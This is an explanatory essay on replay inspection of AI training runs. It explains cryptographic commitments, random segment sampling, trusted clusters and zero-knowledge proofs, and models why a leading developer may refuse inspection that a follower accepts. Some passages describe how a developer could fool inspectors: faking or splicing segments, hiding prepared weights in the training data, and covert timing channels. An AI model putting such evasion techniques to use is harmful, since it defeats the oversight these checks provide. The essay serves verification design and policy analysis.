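# Why leading and lagging AI developers value secrecy differently under replay inspection

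## What replay inspection asks a developer to show

Replay inspection is a method for checking a developer's account of how it trained an AI model. The developer keeps records of the training run, and an inspector reruns chosen parts and compares the results with those records. A government could use the method on companies in its territory, and rival states could use it on each other under an agreement. It remains a proposal for frontier models, the most capable of their day, and no treaty uses it.

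Records detailed enough to repeat a piece of training are also good instructions for training. A developer that opens them to inspectors may prove its honesty but also reveal its methods. How much it reveals depends on the details of the procedure.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed replay inspection as part of a larger scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. The rules might cap the computing power used to train a model, ban certain training data, or require safety work on any model that scores above a threshold in tests. AI chips would log fingerprints of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Inspectors would sample the chips, and the developer would have to produce a training history that explains each fingerprint. Inspectors would then test that history by replay, a method Shavit took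 from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let developers prove that a model was theirs.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) later described replay as one of several checks. In their framework, an inspector has to confirm that a developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. Replay helps confirm that the declarations are accurate. For the other three, Baker and colleagues turn to methods such as tests of finished models, power meters, taps on network cables and whistleblowers.

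These checks depend on one another, so the developer has to report more. To rule out a hidden run, an inspector needs the declared work to account for nearly all of the chips' time. Shavit points out that a developer would have to save and report records for every run that used a sampled chip, even small ones, because without the record nobody can tell a fragment of a minor experiment from a fragment of a large forbidden run. The records would therefore cover unpublished experiments as well as the flagship model.

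### One inspection, step by step

Training changes the weights in a long series of small steps, each computed from a batch of data. Developers save the state of the run at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment, which is the unit an inspector replays.

The developer begins by declaring the run. In Shavit's scheme the full record has three parts: the settings (including the random seed that makes the run repeatable), the training data in the order of use, and the series of checkpoints. At this stage the developer keeps all of that to itself and hands over only a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the record without revealing it. If the developer later alters one number in one checkpoint, the fingerprint no longer matches. A standard construction, the Merkle tree, condenses thousands of such fingerprints into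 a single short value and still lets the developer prove afterwards that a particular checkpoint was among them. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a rule of this kind: developers would commit all checkpoints and the training data behind them, unrevealed, to at least one independent body. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

The inspector chooses what to replay only after the developer has committed to its records. A developer who knew the choice in advance could train those segments honestly and fake the others. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the full procedure for a less adversarial setting, in which one scientist checks another's training run. For each segment, the trainer records the starting weights, the internal state of the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes of weight), which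 batches were used and the final weights. The trainer commits to these records after every pass through the data. The verifier then selects segments using a random number generated after the commitment, such as one taken from the next entry in a public ledger.

For each segment drawn, the developer opens the records to the verifier. The verifier checks them against the commitment, loads the starting checkpoint and reruns the same steps on the same batches in the same order. It then compares the resulting weights, *W′*, with the weights the developer committed to, *W*. The segment passes if the distance between them, ‖*W* − *W′*‖, is below a small tolerance.

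The tolerance is there because computers round. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and a different order of addition gives a slightly different sum. Over a whole run these differences accumulate until two honest repetitions diverge, which is one reason to replay short segments. Another is that a full repetition needs as much computing power as the original. A tolerance also leaves some room to cheat, so a tighter comparison would help the inspector. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the computations of language models down to the last bit, for four types of Nvidia chip, on an ordinary processor. That work covers inference, the running of a finished model, but not training. An exact comparison also requires more disclosure than a loose one, because the verifier must know the developer's hardware, software versions,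 batch sizes and way of dividing the work among chips.

Alongside replay, Nguyen and colleagues tried a check that requires the developer to show less: the trainer submits only summary statistics for each step. This caught some kinds of tampering. But when a trainer invented a run and filled the record with statistics copied from genuine training, replay could tell it from an honest run, while none of the statistical detectors they tried could.

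### Why a few replays can police a long run

Suppose a developer has faked a share *s* of the segments and the inspector replays *k* segments drawn at random. Each draw misses the fakes with probability 1 − *s*, so the inspector catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. For a 95 percent chance of catching one, the inspector needs 29 replays if a tenth of the run is fake and 299 if a hundredth is. These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, so in a run of a million segments, 299 replays repeat only about 0.03 percent of the training. Nguyen and colleagues derived this bound for wholly fabricated segments, and their measurements roughly agreed with it.

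Detecting one violation is enough against the opponent Shavit has in mind, a "covert adversary" who breaks the rules only while still able to look compliant. The same arithmetic applies to sampling chips. Shavit estimated that, with ten million AI chips in the world, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. This would require about 232 people. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

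Replaying randomly chosen segments is unlikely to catch a few well-placed false ones. A developer could splice together pieces of several genuine runs, so that only the segments at the joins are false. If one segment in ten thousand is false, 299 replays find it about 3 percent of the time. For this case, Baker and colleagues suggest testing every segment with checks that need little compute, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights. A developer could also write training code that merely copies in weights prepared beforehand and hidden in the data, and the replay would then match perfectly. Against such tricks they list further demands: starting weights and a data order that are provably random, code with the recognisable structure of ordinary training, and intermediate results that the inspector can reproduce. They do not know which of these would suffice, but nearly all of them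 would expose more of the run to inspection.

Sampling also spares the inspector more than it spares the developer. A checkpoint holds every weight of the model at that moment, and the code and most settings are much the same from one segment to the next. Only the exposure of data grows roughly in step with the number of replays. So a single segment from late in the run, replayed in the open, could show an inspector a nearly finished model and most of the recipe for it. (Whether a treaty could exempt such segments is a separate matter.)

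No one has tested any of this at the scale of frontier models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters (weights) or more. The models in *SciCheck* had between 100,000 and 500,000. Even at that size, the full system wrongly rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs, depending on the type of model. Errors at that rate are a nuisance among scientists but could cause a diplomatic incident between states.

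### Who can see the content

Proposals differ in whose machine runs the replay and in what the replay outputs, but no serious proposal has the developer simply hand its files to the inspector.

**Replay on hardware the inspector trusts.** The developer's weights, code and data all go into the machine, and the developer is protected because little more than a verdict may leave it. Shavit proposed a small "trusted cluster", cut off from outside networks, that both sides would accept. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and guards the chips while the developer controls everything that goes out. The software exists in small experiments such as *SciCheck*, but the cluster is harder to build. Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and a year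 later Baker and colleagues still listed it among the things to build.

In **replay on hardware the developer trusts**, the content never leaves the developer's control, and the inspector sees only commitments. A device on the network cables fingerprints the data centre's traffic as it happens. The developer later re-runs a piece of work that the inspector has picked, and the new fingerprint has to match the old one. This exposes the timing and volume of the work but almost nothing of its substance. The weakness for the inspector is that a match shows only that the same computation ran twice, not whether the rules allowed it. Designs that draw on these ideas are recent and exist mainly on paper. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to match fingerprints but leaves the details of the checking cluster to later work. *Verifying AI Compute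 by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* adds random challenges, in which the developer must show that a permitted computation predicts a chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less unexplained output in which to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

A **zero-knowledge proof** replaces the replay with a short proof that a committed computation was done correctly, which anyone can check without seeing the private inputs. In principle this exposes the least, but current systems for language models generally hide the weights and leave the architecture, the model's basic design, public. It is also slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single step of light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on to a finished model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as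 the step itself. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques. They instead prove that a committed checkpoint reaches a certain score on data the auditor picks afterwards. This takes minutes or less for the parts of the computation they measured, but it certifies only the finished model. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model, which is what a replay is meant to check.

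The choice in 2026 is therefore between replay, which could work fairly soon if both sides came to trust a machine, and more private methods that prove less or cost far more. Leaks through the equipment, custody of the copies, secure enclaves inside chips and data protection law all affect how well any of these methods would protect secrets.

### The secrets, and who holds them

The secrets at stake include the model's weights, algorithmic secrets and data. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train a better or cheaper model, such as an architecture, a data recipe or a training method. A trick that took a year to find may fit in a paragraph, so a barrier that would stop the theft of terabytes of weights may still let it through. The data may be private, licensed or expensive to produce.

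Position information is knowledge of how far along a developer is and what resources it has, not of how to copy its work. Commitments do not hide it well, because an attentive rival can learn a good deal from the declaration of a run, the dates of its checkpoints and the number of chips involved, even if nobody opens a file. Baker and colleagues regard weights and algorithms as the core property of an AI company, and consider a declaration of which data centres it owns less sensitive because competitors can do less with it directly. How much a rival could gain from each kind of secret is an empirical question, and this ranking need not hold for every rival.

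The leader is the developer whose best model is ahead, and the follower is one that is behind but still competing. Both may be firms, or both may be states, with each state answering for the companies on its territory. This matters because it affects who employs the inspector. When a government inspects two domestic firms, the follower learns the leader's secrets only if they leak from the regulator. Two states could agree to give the job to an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, where the same would be largely true. But they could also inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, and then the inspector who draws the leader's segments would work for the follower.

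## The argument that disclosure costs the leader more

Others could learn more from a developer that is ahead than from one that is behind. If replay reveals part of what a developer knows to an inspector, the leader can expect to lose more than a follower would, and may refuse terms that the follower would sign.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applied similar reasoning to the United States and China. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagined an agreement under which both states declare any training run above a set size in advance and let monitors check it. If neither state expects a small lead to last, each may gain from the warning it gets about the other. But a large enough lead might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, which warning would weaken. The state likely to fall behind might then welcome monitoring, while the leader would have no incentive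 to join.

A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan included more openness from AI companies. The group favours making almost all frontier research public, the most open of four arrangements it considered. But it expects the leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose this, because competitors could catch up and rival governments could use what they learned. In Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, welcomed the idea but also expected leading companies to lose most of their valuable intellectual property and the United States to lose a huge part of its lead over China.

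These writers were discussing openness or monitoring in general, not an inspector who replays a few segments inside a sealed machine. To apply to replay, the argument needs five premises:

1. Replay reveals something beyond whether the developer complied.
2. What it reveals can help a rival.
3. The leader knows more that the follower lacks than the follower knows that the leader lacks.
4. A shorter lead is a real loss to the leader.
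5. Each side accepts inspection only if the benefit exceeds its secrecy cost, the loss it expects from what the inspection reveals.

### What evidence would test the premises

Designers of verification schemes worry that an inspection will reveal more than compliance. Scher and Thiergart want developers to be able to show that chips are not part of a large training run while revealing as little as possible about what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues observe that outsiders may want to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour, and replay opens that history to inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the general problem the transparency-security trade-off, because monitoring that is open enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to threaten the inspected side. One could measure this risk for replay by giving a skilled team everything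 a proposed system reveals and seeing how much of the training recipe they can reconstruct. Daley mentions work that measured leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that work does not show that a whole inspection regime could withstand a hostile state.

A leak also has to be useful to the follower, which may lack the chips or engineers to exploit a recipe or may be about to discover it anyway. The direct test would be to give one team the records of an old training run, withhold them from another, and time both. Models give a rougher estimate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) follows the AI Futures Project in assuming that a follower is six months behind and would need about twelve months to draw level if the leader stopped. A follower that had kept pace purely through its own research would need only about six. The slower catch-up implies that the follower had been getting most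 of its progress, 81 percent at the start, from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That share depends on the assumptions, and in a simpler version of the calculation it is 94 percent for a four-month lag and 58 percent for an eight-month lag. It also describes knowledge that spreads without any inspectors, whereas the argument holds only if replay inspection spreads more.

If the leader is ahead because of better methods, it almost certainly knows more that the follower doesn't than vice versa. But it may be ahead for other reasons. Planned Obsolescence attributes a big part of the American lead to computing power, which a follower can't get from a training record. The best witnesses would be researchers who have worked on both sides, since they could say which methods each side had that the other lacked.

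Leaders talk as if a shorter lead were a loss. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that America and its allies should not squander their advantage over China or make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply in the ChinAI newsletter, disputed the assumption that the contest will be settled within about two years. If it lasts for decades, a month of lead is worth much less. Such statements are weak evidence either way, particularly from a company that wants tighter export controls. Better evidence would be how much leaders pay to stay ahead, for example in security spending or in revenue they forgo to keep a method private.

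The remaining premise, about how firms and governments decide, would gain support if leaders that refused one form of inspection accepted a more confidential one, or accepted the same one after the danger grew. The second change is plausible. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), states are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security has been a low priority, and this may change as the risks become pressing.

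Gan builds a similar condition into a formal game. Two countries can agree to pause AI development, but each has to pay for monitoring and joins only if what remains is better than racing. Gan deliberately leaves out the security loss from transparency, which would have to come out of the same gain. In the paper's example, restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing to each country before monitoring is subtracted. Monitoring takes about 0.86 of this at the start, leaving roughly 0.64 to cover any loss of secrecy. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could catch up faster and would take more monitoring to deter. By month 18 only about 0.04 is left. The units are arbitrary and Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but even a modest loss of secrecy could end an agreement that looks worthwhile without it.

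### A worked example

A simpler model isolates the difference between leader and follower. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. For each side, let

secrecy cost = chance of a leak × months the leak saves the rival × value of a month of lead.

Suppose inspection carries a 20 percent chance of a leak and both sides value a month of lead at 10. A leak from the leader would save the follower 3 months, so the leader's expected loss is 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6. A leak from the follower would save the leader only 0.3 months, so the follower's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6. Verified restraint, the assurance that the other side is keeping to the rules, is worth 4 to each. Inspection therefore leaves the follower with a net gain of 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 and the leader with a net loss of 6 − 4 = 2, so the follower accepts and the leader refuses.

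The leader expects to lose 0.6 months of lead (about 18 days) in exchange for assurance that its rival is complying, which it values at 0.4 months (about 12 days). So the disagreement is only about whether that assurance is worth 18 days of lead.

| Change from the base case | Leader's net | Follower's net | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +3.4 | Follower only |
| Leak chance falls to 10% | +1 | +3.7 | Both |
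| A leak is certain | −26 | +1 | Follower only |
| Leader's leak saves 1 month | +2 | +3.4 | Both |
| A month of lead is worth 5 | +1 | +3.7 | Both |
| Verified restraint is worth 8 | +2 | +7.4 | Both |
| Verified restraint is worth 0.5 | −5.5 | −0.1 | Neither |
| Follower's leak also saves 3 months | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| Leader's leak saves 1 month, follower's saves 3 | +2 | −2 | Leader only |

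With the other inputs held fixed, the leader would accept replay inspection if the chance of a leak fell below about 13 percent, a leak saved the follower less than 2 months, a month of lead were worth less than 6.7 units, or verified restraint were worth more than 6 units. The follower is much harder to deter, because it would lose only 3 units even if a leak were certain.

Disclosure would hurt the leader ten times as much as the follower only because the leader's secrets would save a rival ten times as many months. Better security would reduce both losses by the same proportion, as would a race in which each month mattered less. Either change may persuade the leader to join the agreement, but the follower would be the more reluctant party only if the two sides differed in some other way, for instance if the follower had valuable secrets of its own or gained less from the agreement.

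The model also treats its inputs as independent, but they are not. Anything that makes a leak less likely may also make the inspection less informative. Suppose the leader narrows the inspectors' access until the chance of a leak is 10 percent, which lowers its expected loss from a leak to 3. If the narrower access also reduces the value of the assurance from 4 to 2.5, the leader still refuses the inspection.

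Daley thinks this could become a loop. A state that fears what monitors might infer restricts their access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the original fear. Better AI speeds up the cycle because it might reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments from a series of bare compliance reports, combined with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. A cautious state would also have to consider what future systems could extract from the monitors' stored data. Daley's remedy is to let the inspected side check what monitors collected, kept and passed on, though whether that can work against a determined state is, in Daley's word, "conjecture".

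The leader also bears a loss that confidentiality cannot remove. In Daley's case the leader loses by giving warning, which is what the agreement exists to provide. The follower receives this position information even if the replay itself leaks nothing, so a perfect zero-knowledge proof would not prevent the loss. Suppose the news that a large run is under way lets the follower mobilise and save half a month. The leader then loses 1 × 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is already more than 4.

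### A regime of followers

In the base case, only the follower joins whenever verified restraint is worth between 0.6 and 6. In a voluntary scheme with many developers, refusals would come disproportionately from the leading ones, because the others have the most to learn from them. This selective participation is worse for safety than the same number of random refusals, because the runs that most need checking are those that produce capabilities nobody has handled before, and leaders usually carry these out. Inspectors would mostly certify models equivalent to ones the leader had built some months earlier.

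Between two states, such an agreement would probably collapse. The follower valued inspection at 4 because it expected assurance about the leader. With the leader outside, the follower would lose 0.6 in secrecy and gain little, so it should leave too. A group of followers might still find it worthwhile to check one another, but the leader would remain unchecked. If Gan is right that followers draw much of their progress from the leader, the leader's unchecked work would also soon reach the scheme's members.

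Refusals by followers also matter, but their effect is delayed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They reject voluntary submission of AI chips to monitoring because some owners would refuse and even willing owners would suspect each other of hiding chips. They propose instead that a coalition track down the chips and monitor them.

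A government can also require firms on its own territory to join, so the leader's refusal need not be final in a domestic scheme. Under the agreement Daley imagines, national law would bind the laboratories and cloud companies. The choice would then rest with the leading state, which no higher authority can oblige to join. Daley writes that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," and a government that regards its companies' lead as a national asset may weigh disclosure the same way the companies do.

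### A leader who fears a shared catastrophe

The obvious objection is that 4 is far too low, because it means the leader would give up only twelve days of lead to know that its rival was keeping to the rules. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race could kill everyone, including the winner, would surely give up more. Suppose the leader would trade 100 months of lead, or 1,000 units, to avoid a catastrophe for certain. An inspection that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points is then worth 6 units, which just covers the leader's secrecy cost, and any larger reduction makes joining attractive.

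Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would race for superintelligence only if they expected it to bring a decisive military advantage. The prospect of that advantage would give rivals reason to attack before the system was finished, and a system able to defeat armies would threaten its owner if the owner lost control. Each state should therefore prefer restraint if it is confident that the other is holding back too. They call this a trust dilemma, in contrast to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. Because a treaty would benefit states so much, they expect states to accept a relatively high risk of revealing sensitive information.

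One of their examples shows why verification would be valuable. A state thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds itself, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspection brought the second estimate below 10 percent, the state would do better to hold back, and it might accept leaking a few training methods. Scher and colleagues reason similarly about their own proposal, which they admit would cede the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. They hold that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They also concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

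It would be premature to treat the objection as decisive, however large the danger, because the beliefs that make restraint more valuable can also make a lead more valuable.

If superintelligence would be decisive, being first is also worth more. Multiplying both the benefit and the value of a month by five lowers the leader's net from −2 to −10.

A cautious leader may even want its lead so that it has time to make its models safer before a rival catches up. In one of Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12. With the longer pause, the probability of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but by the same mechanism, a leader whose secrets leak has less time for safety work.

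Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has supported outside verification while also wanting to protect a lead. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for slower development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that others could verify its promises. It also presented coordinated slowing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, said that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. By then, evaluators from third parties such as METR had begun work. METR does not compete with Anthropic, so the company could accept close scrutiny without opening its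 training records to a rival.

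## What a follower could learn and how much it would gain

The worked example assumed that a leak would save the follower three months and the leader only about nine days. Realistic figures would depend on what information could leak from a replay and what that information would let a follower do that it could not do otherwise.

### Weights are large and recipes are small

Replay brings a model's weights and the recipe for making them into the same machine, but the two differ enormously in size. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. An algorithmic secret often comes to a few sentences, perhaps a single one. (Toner runs a centre for security and technology research at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

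Suppose a replay machine has a hidden channel to the outside, for instance through tiny variations in the timing of its outputs, and physical isolation limits that channel to 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits and would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years, to leak. A training recipe of 100 kilobytes, about 16,000 words, takes up 800,000 bits and would leak in about 13 minutes.

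| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Channel that would need a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2.8 trillion parameters | 2.8 terabytes | 710 years | 710 kilobits per second |
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 250 years | 250 kilobits per second |
| Training recipe | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes | 1 bit every 39 seconds |
| A few sentences | 300 bytes | 2.4 seconds | 1 bit every 3.7 hours |

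The largest model in the table is the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

Engineers can therefore protect weights with a fairly loose limit on the channel's speed. Even a channel a hundred times faster would need two and a half years to carry a trillion parameters. To hold back the recipe for a year, engineers would have to make the channel about 40,000 times slower, and a few sentences would still get through in about a day. Complete training datasets are as safe as weights, because leading developers train on trillions of words and a trillion words fill about 6 terabytes. But a note on how the developer chose, filtered and ordered the data is short enough to get through quickly, and an inspector who has read the code doesn't need a channel.

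The narrowest useful output is one bit per segment, pass or fail. Replaying 299 segments would probably expose a run that is one percent fake, and would produce 299 bits, enough for 37 characters of uncompressed text. A machine that used these verdicts to leak information would also have to fail genuine segments, which the developer would notice. The verdicts therefore pose little danger, and the main risk is the machine's other output, including the error reports and explanations that both sides would want when a segment failed.

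A leader could thus accept a perfect guarantee that its weights won't leak and still refuse replay, because its methods could leak. Stolen weights would be a bigger loss, since the thief would get the model's abilities without the team, months of research, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop it. A leaked method gives a follower less, because the follower still has to train a model. But method leaks are much harder to prevent, and the follower can use the method in every later model.

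Governments could learn a lot from a developer's test results, the goals it trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and how far AI already automates its research. Toner argues that disclosing most of this would do little competitive harm if companies did it appropriately. Architectures, training recipes and full datasets are more sensitive, but a replay machine needs them as inputs.

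### The size of the lead

A leak probably matters less when the leader is three months ahead than when it is three years ahead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, in data through late 2025.

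Estimates from 2026 are mostly similar or shorter. In the spring, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) placed that Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. (CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models.) Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January. The shortest estimate, also one of the latest, comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counted the days open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

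The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the choice of test. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. Late in the year, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The company had just added harder tasks and more private tests, and the Kimi model fell from fourth place to twelfth. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), thinks the new tests may have exposed a gap that the old ones missed.

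A model can look close behind on one task and far behind on another. In July, Kimi K3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' test of office work. That same week, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it had scored 32.2 percent on cyber tests by British and American government institutes, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Its October successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that it roughly matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. In July, AISI, the British institute, had estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

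All of these figures compare released models, so they leave out whatever either side has kept in house. With that caveat, a lead of three to eight months seems a fair summary for late 2026. A good enough leak could save a follower more time than the length of the lead. In Gan's illustration, a follower six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

The third premise is about methods, and a higher score also doesn't prove better methods. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 after perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure Epoch labels speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November after about 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly a sixteenth as many.

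Two other models from that summer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba, are closer in size, each having taken nearly 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI's scored 140 and Alibaba's 145, though the margins of error overlap. The comparison isn't a fair one, because OpenAI had little reason to put its best secrets into a model it was giving away, and Alibaba may have learned from American models. Still, the scores give little reason to think that the American lead in 2025 rested mainly on methods that Chinese developers lacked. If much of that lead came from computing power, the leader has fewer useful secrets than its lead implies.

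### What it takes to use a leaked method

The value of a leaked method can be roughly measured in months of progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Growth in compute contributed about as much again, so the effective compute behind the best models grew about tenfold a year. At that pace, a leaked method that halved the compute needed would be worth about 3.6 months of progress (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of a year). A method that made training 10 percent more efficient would be worth about 15 days.

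So three months is a plausible gain from a major discovery or a whole recipe, but not from a typical trick. Faster progress would shrink the gain in months, because developers would cover more ground in each one. There is some sign that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year at the frontier after September 2024, but in its more recent figures for open models, a gap of 8 points corresponds to four months, which implies about 24 points a year.

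The follower also needs chips. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic advocates export controls, so it has an interest in presenting chips as decisive, but it reasonably argues that a better algorithm multiplies the compute a developer has and cannot replace it.

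A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would still have only a tenth after learning the method, which limits the harm a leak does to the leader. But finding such methods takes many experiments, which require compute, so a leak would spare the follower the work it is least equipped to do. Chan reports that scarcity has already pushed Chinese developers to look for efficient designs, such as models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text. They are therefore well placed to recognize the value of a good method.

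Some methods help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. These innovations explained less than a factor of 10, and others taken from other studies added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, mainly the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

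For example, a leaked method might save a factor of 8 at the leader's scale, with the saving halving for each tenfold reduction in compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then save a factor of 4, and one with a hundredth would save a factor of 2. A small follower might test the method, find little benefit and discard it. The leader's most valuable secrets may therefore be worth most to its nearest rivals and little to everyone else. That makes leaks somewhat less worrying in a scheme with many members, but not in an agreement between two large states.

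Skill is harder to copy than text. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what early atomic spying might teach about AI, gives the example of research taste, the trained sense of which problems are worth attempting. Spies can hardly pass this on without moving people. According to the study, espionage is likely to matter less if progress comes mainly from making existing designs larger, although an imitator would still need a lot of engineering detail.

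Replay records might convey more of this judgement than a stolen design would, because they would include failed experiments. A follower short of chips could save a lot of compute by not repeating them. This would matter most if inspectors could read the records directly, and it gives a leader a reason to resist opening its experimental runs to inspection, even when it would open the final run.

### Other routes to the same knowledge

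A leak through inspection harms the leader only if the follower would not have learned the secret in time some other way. Toner argues similarly that spies can already reach sensitive information inside AI companies, so any added risk from disclosing it to governments should be judged against that baseline. In the worked example, a one-in-three chance that the follower would learn the secret anyway would be just enough to bring the leader to the point of accepting.

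Researchers who change employers or countries take much of what a developer knows with them, including algorithmic secrets. Thieves have also had some success. In 2023 an intruder took details of how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal messages. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, who had copied large volumes of confidential files, many about Google's AI chips, while working there. Three months later hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

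The route that American companies complain about most is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when a competitor does it against their terms of service, usually through disguised accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, cites Anthropic's own disclosures. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. It attributes 28.8 million of those exchanges, made in about six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba.

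How much this helped is uncertain. Distillation mostly produces training data and cannot reproduce a whole model, and Toner thinks it is probably not the main reason Chinese developers stay close. Chan thinks there is a limit to how much it can improve a model, and points to original work in Chinese technical reports. SCSP notes that one can't tell from test scores whether gains came from distillation or from Chinese engineering. Distillation is also an imperfect substitute for replay. It gives a follower examples of what the leader's model can do, while a training record could show how the leader achieved those results. That may be especially useful to a follower that already has the examples.

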